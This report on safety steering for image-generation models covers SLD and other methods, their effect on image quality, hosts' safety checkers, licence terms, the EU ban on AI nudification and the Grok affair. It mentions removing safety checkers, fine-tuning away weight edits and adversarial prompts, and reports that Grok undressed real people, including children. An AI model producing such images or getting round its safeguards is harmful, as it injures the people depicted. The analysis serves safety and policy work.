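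Existing weight edits were also less effective on the students. With ESD on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 8.2% of the teacher's images still contained nudity, compared with 15.0% of the student's. The paper's own edit, DICE, follows the way the fast model was trained. It lowered the rate on FLUX.1 Schnell to 4.6%, while earlier edits left at least 16.1%. For a service that mainly wants to block nudity on a fast model, DICE has more direct evidence behind it than the steering methods have so far. But its strength can't be adjusted for each request, so a service that needs different rules for different users would have to test NAG or VSF on unsafe prompts itself.

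### What steering does to the pictures

Schramowski and colleagues measured SLD's effect on harmless images using FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs and is better when lower. They also showed people an image made with SLD beside one made without it, and asked which was better and which matched the prompt more closely. Yoon and colleagues later measured how well the pictures matched ordinary photo captions using TIFA, a score based on answers to questions about each picture.

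| SLD setting | FID | Looked as good or better | Matched the prompt as well or better | TIFA, Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.43 | – | – | 0.803 |
| Weak | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% | – |
| Medium | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 0.782 |
| Strong | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% | 0.766 |
| Maximum | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 0.720 |

FID gets steadily worse as the strength increases, but people's ratings hardly change, which suggests that they saw no great loss of quality even at the maximum strength. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer the steered images, but the percentages don't establish that because they combine "better" with "equal". If 27% of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the result would be 63.5% without any preference.

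Yoon and colleagues' results are less favourable. At SLD's maximum setting, the TIFA score fell almost as low as the 0.711 for MACE, the weight edit that they criticise for spoiling images. SAFREE scored 0.790, close to the unsteered model. A service that used SLD's maximum setting for everyone would therefore lose much of the quality advantage that steering is supposed to have over a heavy weight edit. It would do better to keep that setting for accounts that need it.

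Steering can also change a picture that still matches its prompt. With Steering Fields on FLUX.1, images scored the same for matching harmless captions as they did without steering. But their FID, measured this time against the unsteered model's own images, was 34.2, where identical images would have scored zero. ESD's was higher, at 47.6. Such changes don't matter to most users, but a designer who reuses an old prompt and its starting noise may not get the same picture.

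A badly chosen activation steering method can do much more damage. Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how often harmful prompts still produced unsafe images, and used CLIP to measure how well images matched harmless captions. The table shows the best results they report for each method without a gate, except that their own method used a box-shaped gate on Infinity.

| Steering | Z-Image, unsafe | Z-Image, caption match | Infinity, unsafe | Infinity, caption match |
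|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Fixed vector | 10.9% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Rescaling and shifting | 1.7% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

The method that rescales and shifts each coordinate has the lowest attack success rate in the table because it ruins the images. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe its output on Infinity as essentially noise, which contains no nudity. An operator who compared the methods by attack success rate alone would therefore choose the worst one.

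Their general complaint that linear steering degrades harmless images applies less to the fixed vector, which is also linear but barely changed the caption match on either model. It might still have altered the images in ways that CLIP doesn't measure. Since it also adds almost no running time, it is a reasonable first choice for a service that can accept somewhat weaker suppression.

Gates can recover some of the caption match lost to steering, but they let more unsafe images through. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues added the box-shaped gate to the rescaling method, its caption match on Infinity rose from 0.07 to 0.25. The share of unsafe images also rose, from zero to 13.5%, because the gate left the method off for some harmful prompts.

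## Does steering help people who run the model themselves or through another host?

Steering can still help many people after a model's weights are released. Many who run a downloaded model don't want to see nudity or gore, and many others use one through a school, an employer or a hosting company that controls the sampler. Steering doesn't stop someone who wants unsafe images, because that person can run the weights without it.

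### Unsafe images that nobody asked for

Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts counted as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images 34% to 52% of the time, depending on the category. Schramowski and colleagues also ran the prompts with SLD's strong configuration and on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. The table shows the share of images the classifiers flagged.

| Category | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 with strong SLD | Version 2.0, no steering |
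|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 15% | 44% |
| Harassment | 34% | 13% | 40% |
| Violence | 43% | 17% | 44% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Sexual content | 35% | 9% | 29% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 20% | 51% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 9% | 37% |

The filtered model did better on sexual content and about the same or worse in the other categories. Steering lowered the rate in each of the seven categories by at least 60%. Someone who picks a filtered model to avoid unwanted images could therefore still get violent ones, and steering would help with those.

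I2P is weak evidence about accidentally generated images, though. Some of the people who wrote the prompts presumably wanted the images they got, and a user can request a nude without using any word that a toxicity detector would flag.

The country experiment is better evidence because its prompt can be read innocently. Someone might type a country's name followed by "body" to compare average body sizes, and the model did draw such comparisons for "U.S. American body". But for Japan, over 75% of the 100 images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%.

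The training data probably explains much of this. Among the 100 training images closest to the phrase "Japanese body", about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. A user who knows nothing about the data cannot predict this.

Strong SLD lowered the share of nude images to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Japan's share fell from more than twice the average to 1.3 times the average. Some bias remained, as the countries with the most nudity before steering still tended to have the most afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, steering lowered the average from 12% to 6%.

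These rates are for one ambiguous phrase and two models from 2022. Friedrich and colleagues' figure of about 1% for safe prompts is probably closer to everyday use of their models, where steering has far fewer accidents to prevent.

### Why a willing user would leave steering on

A person who doesn't want nude pictures gains little by switching off steering that makes them less likely. If someone generates four pictures from the Japanese prompt and each has an independent 75% chance of being nude, the chance of at least one nude picture is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%. If steering lowers the chance for each picture to 12%, the chance of at least one falls to 40%.

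The obvious alternative is to rely on a safety checker and try again whenever it withholds a picture. Which of the two is faster depends on how often the prompt goes wrong. Let an unsteered picture take one unit of time, and let p be the share of unsafe pictures. With a perfect checker, the average time per usable picture is

1/(1 − p)

SLD takes about 1.45 times as long per picture, judging by the timings that Yoon and colleagues published. If it leaves a smaller unsafe share p′ for the checker to withhold, the average time is

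1.45/(1 − p′)

For the Japanese prompt, this gives 4.0 units with the checker alone and 1.65 with SLD added. For the average country, the two are almost equal, at 1.54 and 1.60. If only 1% of pictures are unsafe, the checker alone takes 1.01 units, and adding SLD raises that to about 1.45. Someone with a single graphics card who mostly makes landscapes could reasonably rely on the checker alone. Steering is worth the time it takes on prompts about people, and it also spares the user unsafe pictures that a real checker would miss.

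Some users may prefer the steered pictures. Although ratings in Schramowski and colleagues' user study were nearly constant, people moved from indifference towards a preference for the steered picture as the strength rose. The researchers suspect that stronger steering adds cheerful details, such as happy pets. Such details would not suit every picture, for example an illustration for a ghost story.

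A local user can also choose what to avoid, such as the skyscrapers in Yoon and colleagues' example, and nobody has to enforce the setting because the user wants it.

### When someone else administers the machine

Students and employees often have no say in which software their school or company runs. The University of Florida's *Flux.1 Dev* describes a service that offers FLUX.1 [dev], whose weights anyone can download, through the university's own programming interface for 1.25 cents a picture. In the example requests, the user sets the prompt and the number, size, quality and format of the pictures, but nothing that controls steering. A student could run the same model without restriction at home, but can't reconfigure the university's service.

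The documentation doesn't mention steering, so this example shows only who could apply it. The documentation also lists the model's availability as "Cloud Provider", which suggests that another company runs the sampler for the university. If so, the university can apply only the steering that company supports, unless it moves the model to its own machines.

How effective steering is depends heavily on how an administrator installs the model. If a school puts the weights on every laptop, steering lasts only as long as pupils can't run other software on those laptops. If the school runs the model on a server and gives pupils a web page, the pupils are in the same position as users of a hosted service. They can still visit another site on their phones. But a teacher who sets an exercise on the human body mainly needs the school's own tool not to generate nudes, and the administrator can arrange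 that without the developer's help.

### Hosts that did not train the model

Hosting companies have the same power on a larger scale. Civitai, a site where people share image models, trains none itself. Users can download the models or generate pictures with them on the site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how Civitai began to steer the pictures generated on its site in December 2023, after 404 Media reported that people were using the site to make sexual images of children.

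Civitai steered image models at inference time, though it had developed none of them. It already offered an optional embedding, a small learned addition to the encoded prompt, that made pictures less explicit. It then introduced a second embedding to keep children out of sexual images, and applied it automatically whenever a prompt contained a mature theme or keyword. By the evening of its first day, Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images.

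OctoML, which generated pictures from Civitai users' prompts on Amazon's servers, had even more direct control. That same week it added its own filter, which blocked the prompt "woman nude" and, according to a Civitai community manager, would probably block harmless pictures too. Civitai couldn't remove the filter and told users to complain to OctoML. OctoML then ended the relationship, and Civitai announced that it had found a possible replacement and that adult images might return the next day. A supplier that runs the sampler can impose a safeguard on the services that send it prompts, but only until they find another supplier.

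Civitai later adopted semi-permeable membranes, which are small adapters trained to suppress a concept. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), a child-safety organisation's collection of companies' accounts of their own safeguards, describes how the site attaches them to models it runs itself. These adapters are closer to a detachable weight edit than to guidance, but as with steering, whoever loads the model decides whether to use them.

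According to an earlier report in the series, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), Civitai used the adapters only for pictures generated on its site, not in the models it offered for download. By the 2025 report, the company had tried them on one series of downloadable models and was testing a wider rollout. It also restricted some models to its own machines so that its filters and adapters would always apply.

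Visitors to the same website could thus get the same checkpoint with protection if they pressed "generate" and without it if they pressed "download". Because the developer was the same in both cases, the difference can be explained by who controlled the sampler, not by who made the model. Thorn relies on Civitai's own reporting, so its account is better evidence of the company's policy than of how well the adapters work.

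Steering may also suit hosts that keep few records. Cloudflare's *flux-2-dev* lists FLUX.2 [dev] with zero data retention. A host that stores no prompts or pictures can't search them for patterns of abuse, but it can still steer each picture while generating it.

### What libraries and hosts ship today

Few libraries or hosts seem to turn steering on for everyone. The SLD pipeline in Diffusers steers by default, but users have to choose it, and Hugging Face has deprecated it. People can still use it, but Hugging Face no longer tests it or accepts changes to it, and advises users who have problems to return to the last version of Diffusers that supported it. The pipeline is also built for the CLIP text encoder and the type of network in early Stable Diffusion, so it would not run a FLUX model.

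The newer guidance system in Diffusers applies ordinary classifier-free guidance by default, so someone who loads a recent model in the usual way gets no safety steering. A safety term would be easy to add, but Hugging Face describes the system's guidance components as tools to "improve generation quality and control".

Hosts mostly provide a safety checker instead of steering. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company keeps a checker on for everyone who runs SDXL or Flux models on its website, including other people's fine-tuned versions. API customers can turn it off, because it sometimes blocks harmless images and they may prefer a different check. fal has a similar setting for FLUX.1 [dev], which is switched on in its example request. Eachlabs' *Safety Checker* describes a checker that is on by default and that callers can turn off for some models, although the company's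 child-safety rules always apply.

Hosts that offer these switches put a lot of trust in their customers. If a company builds a drawing app on one of these hosts and turns the checker off, the app's images go unchecked unless the company adds its own checker. Stability AI is stricter. According to its *Request to disable default safeguards*, customers must describe their own moderation, show that it works and sign an agreement that makes them responsible for it before Stability AI will disable its safeguards.

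Volunteer networks can also have default safeguards. On AI Horde, people use their own graphics cards to generate pictures for strangers. The default rules in *safety*, part of its software kit horde-sdk, censor sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content.

SLD is available on Replicate as an adaptation of Schramowski and colleagues' official code. According to its description, it changes an offending picture instead of returning a black square. Users have to find and choose this separate model, so it protects only people who already know they want it.

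### How many people keep the defaults?

There seem to be no good figures on how many people change the safety settings of a model they run themselves. Software that runs on someone's own computer often sends no data back to its developers. Invoke, for instance, offers both a hosted image generator and an open-source version that people run themselves. It told Thorn that it had detected 3,302 prompts for sexual material involving children on the hosted version, and that it collects no data from the open-source one.

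According to a later *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), Civitai reported that prompts breaking its child-safety rules made up 0.027% of all requests, or about one in 3,700. That figure leaves out prompts the site failed to detect, and many of the other requests may have been for adult nudity. Civitai's automatic embedding was used for 1.4 million images in a day, which shows how widely a default can apply but not how many users would have kept it, since they had no choice.

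Early tutorials on removing Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and lexica.art's unrestricted generator, show that some people turn safeguards off, but not how many. Hosts that let users switch the checker off could count the requests sent without it. Those counts would cover only programmers who use a paid service, and hobbyists at home may behave quite differently.

### Do safe defaults give false assurance?

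A default can make people feel safer than they are. A parent who installs SLD might wrongly assume that nudity can no longer appear. The Diffusers pipeline turns steering off below a certain value of the safety scale, so a person who enters a small number hoping for gentle steering gets none. Hugging Face no longer tests the pipeline, so a fault that weakened the steering might go unnoticed.

How much harm this does depends on what the assurance replaces. If a teacher stops checking pictures because the software has steering, the class sees whatever unsafe pictures steering leaves. In the country test, strong SLD left 9.25/35, or about 26%, of them. The default therefore makes things worse only if the teacher would have caught more than 74%. A teacher who approves every picture before the class sees it would probably catch that many. One who only glances at screens while walking around the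 room probably wouldn't, and in that class the default would reduce the number of unsafe pictures even if everybody trusted it too much.

People who run the model at home usually have no check for steering to replace, because they see each picture as soon as the model finishes it. Overconfidence in steering could still lead them to try riskier prompts or let a child use the computer, but this would have to happen often to cancel out a reduction of about three-quarters.

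The objection is stronger against a company that uses a default to justify releasing a model or leaving out other checks, because a default gives little reason to expect that fewer people will misuse the model deliberately.

Operators can reduce the false assurance by telling users what the steering covers. When Civitai began to attach its embedding automatically, users asked why it was appearing on their images, and one thought it looked "a little shady". The SLD pipeline handles this better by returning, with every picture, a list of the concepts it steered away from, or an empty value if steering was off. A school could display that list beside the picture.

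## What do licences and laws ask of those who release or host a model?

A company that releases weights can't control the sampler on someone else's computer, but it can attach conditions to the download. Some licences for image models require safeguards, and since 2 December 2026 European Union law has effectively required them against certain sexual images.

### Licence conditions

Black Forest Labs sells licences to businesses that want to run its downloadable FLUX [dev] models on their own machines. Under its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, the customer must either maintain filters that prevent unlawful or infringing content or make sure someone reviews the pictures before they are distributed. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain the same clause.

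The terms require the business that runs the model either to filter unlawful content or to have people review the output. Steering would plausibly count as a filter, since the clause covers measures that stop a model from creating unlawful content. A business could therefore remove steering if it used human review instead. The terms don't require filters for lawful nudity or gore.

Other FLUX models come with different conditions. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people make with the software. FLUX.1 [dev] is free for non-commercial use, but users must share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading it from Hugging Face. The company may know who downloaded the model, but it can't see what they generate. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License* also requires anyone who passes on a copy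 of the model to include the licence.

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applied to everyone who used the company's models, including people who ran the weights themselves. It took effect on 31 July 2025, and Stability AI now labels it a prior version. The policy prohibited users from circumventing built-in safeguards, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy*. Users could therefore violate it by switching off a safeguard, even if every picture they then made was harmless.

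The policy's stated penalty was suspension or loss of access. That works against a customer of Stability AI's own service. Someone with their own copy of the weights would lose permission to use them, but the files would still work. Stability AI could in principle sue, but it would first have to find out what the person was doing.

Licence terms are much easier to enforce against hosts. When Stability AI's 2025 acceptable use policy prohibited sexually explicit content, Civitai removed the company's core models from its online generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

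A developer can enforce its rules most directly on a service it runs itself. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes filters on the company's hosted service for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Developers who build on the service can adjust its gore filter but can't adjust or remove these two. The company also released the weights of the [dev] version, and the hosted service's filters don't apply to people who run that version themselves.

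### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to those already in the EU's AI Act. One concerns AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

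This ban doesn't cover much of what steering usually targets, such as violence, an artist's style, or nude pictures of adults who don't exist.

The ban applies to providers, meaning those who develop a system and put it on the market, if the system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also applies if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

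The regulation's recitals, which explain the articles and guide their interpretation, suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Steering isn't mentioned, but the list isn't exhaustive. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round a safeguard, but only those that need no significant technical modification.

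For a hosted service, the legal question is how well the steering works, and steering alone would probably not be enough. Even with SAFREE and DSC combined, about one MMA-Diffusion prompt in six still produced nudity, although that test didn't involve pictures of real people.

A developer who releases weights will find it harder to argue that its safeguards are adequate. Setting the steering strength to zero, or loading the weights into other software, doesn't seem to be a significant technical modification, so a developer whose only protection was steering code or a safety checker could hardly call it adequate. It is less clear whether fine-tuning away a weight edit would count as significant, because it takes some training, though sometimes very little, and the regulation doesn't define the term.

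The type of model probably matters too. FLUX.1 Kontext edits pictures that users upload, so without safeguards a user might need only one prompt to make a forbidden image of a real person. A model that accepts only text usually can't produce a private individual's likeness until the user trains it on photographs of that person, and that training seems closer to a significant modification.

The recitals set higher expectations for providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website, and these providers could be expected to follow up and report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, any provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. Allowing for the release method makes sense because a host can change its sampler the same day, while a developer can't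 change copies that people have already downloaded. This allowance helps a developer less if the safeguards were inadequate from the start, though the initial safeguards also only have to be reasonable for the particular system.

People and organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use it specifically to make the forbidden material. Switching off a safeguard doesn't in itself break the ban. For example, an artist can turn off steering to generate nudes of imaginary adults without breaking it, but a company would break it by turning off steering to generate nude images of a real person without consent.

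### Bare weights and private users

The ban applies less clearly to someone who publishes only a checkpoint. The Swedish commentator Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to forbidden practices. In his reading, the ban can cover someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden images, but it doesn't obviously cover someone who distributes weights.

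The doubt arises because the ban applies to AI systems, and a checkpoint can't produce a picture without a sampler. A developer who publishes weights with a ready-made pipeline would probably find it harder to argue that they haven't released a system. A company that builds a public image service on someone else's weights can hardly argue that the service isn't a system.

The ban probably doesn't apply to someone who makes such images at home for private use, although Alexandersson also writes that it applies to private individuals. The AI Act doesn't apply to the obligations of people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" (Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), and the Digital Omnibus left that paragraph unchanged. The same conduct may still break criminal law, according to the recitals.

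The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000, and a company with a turnover of €1 billion up to €70 million.

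When the ban began to apply, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but even hosted services can stay online after a law takes effect.

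### Grok

In early 2026, people used Grok, a hosted AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in pictures, including children. Safeguards are supposed to prevent such images. Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, described the misuse in July and, in a later post, accused Musk of encouraging it.

These users sent requests to a service that xAI controlled, without needing to download weights or change a sampler. xAI could steer the images, refuse requests or check the results, but whatever safeguards it had at the time were not enough. Black Forest Labs had similar control over its Kontext service and chose filters that its customers can't remove. A company that controls the sampler can add safeguards, but it still has to decide to use them and make them work.

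Because a company controlled the service, regulators also had a company to investigate. The European Commission, the Irish Data Protection Commission and the British regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office each opened formal investigations over sexualised AI images such as Grok's, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. They had to rely on other laws because the nudification ban didn't yet apply.

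The affair may have helped bring about that ban. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus didn't include the ban, but the Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

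The EU ban doesn't cover some of what made Grok notorious, such as the widely promoted use that Masnick mentions, putting people in bathing suits. Realistic pictures of partly undressed adults fall outside the ban if their intimate parts stay covered and they aren't engaged in sexually explicit activity. A service could therefore comply with the ban and still let users make a picture of a colleague in a bikini, although other laws might apply.

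Minnesota's law against nudification technology goes further. It counts the inner thigh as an intimate part, and it applies even if the person in the picture didn't object. xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick is no admirer of Musk, but he agrees that the law is far too broad. In September a judge ruled against xAI. According to Masnick, the judge reasoned that xAI could hardly claim irreparable harm after waiting almost three months to sue.

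### Who should be responsible when a safeguard comes off?

The main argument for holding developers responsible is that they can foresee users removing a safety checker, since tutorials showed how to do it in August 2022. The developer is also the last party able to change every copy, and neither a licence nor the AI Act does much to restrain a private user after release.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, without the user having to remove any safeguard. The watchdog also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

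For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight of the women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others appeared in other ways, such as on a page that put their biography next to a link to a nudification tool. The researchers want the EU's rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, and want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have duties too. They didn't identify which models produced the images, so their audit can't show how much of the harm came from released weights.

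Defenders of open release would put more of the duty on users and hosts. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that open models let researchers and authorities examine how they work. The research on steering supports this, since nearly all of it used models that anyone can download. Stability AI relies on filtered training data and a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use.

The best argument against strict liability for developers is that it could end open release. No known weight edit survives determined retraining, so a developer liable for anything a user might restore could be safe only by keeping the weights private. In July 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia opposed blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). But a duty to filter training data or edit the weights before release is much milder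 than a blanket ban.

Much of the disagreement is about how much work a user must do to remove a safeguard. It seems fair to hold developers responsible when a user only has to change one setting, because developers can foresee this and build some protection into the weights instead. It seems much less fair when someone has gathered thousands of images and retrained the model. The EU's test of "significant technical modification" roughly follows this division, but regulators still have to decide whether a few minutes of fine-tuning with popular software is significant. Hosts should be responsible for the samplers they run, regardless of who trained the model.
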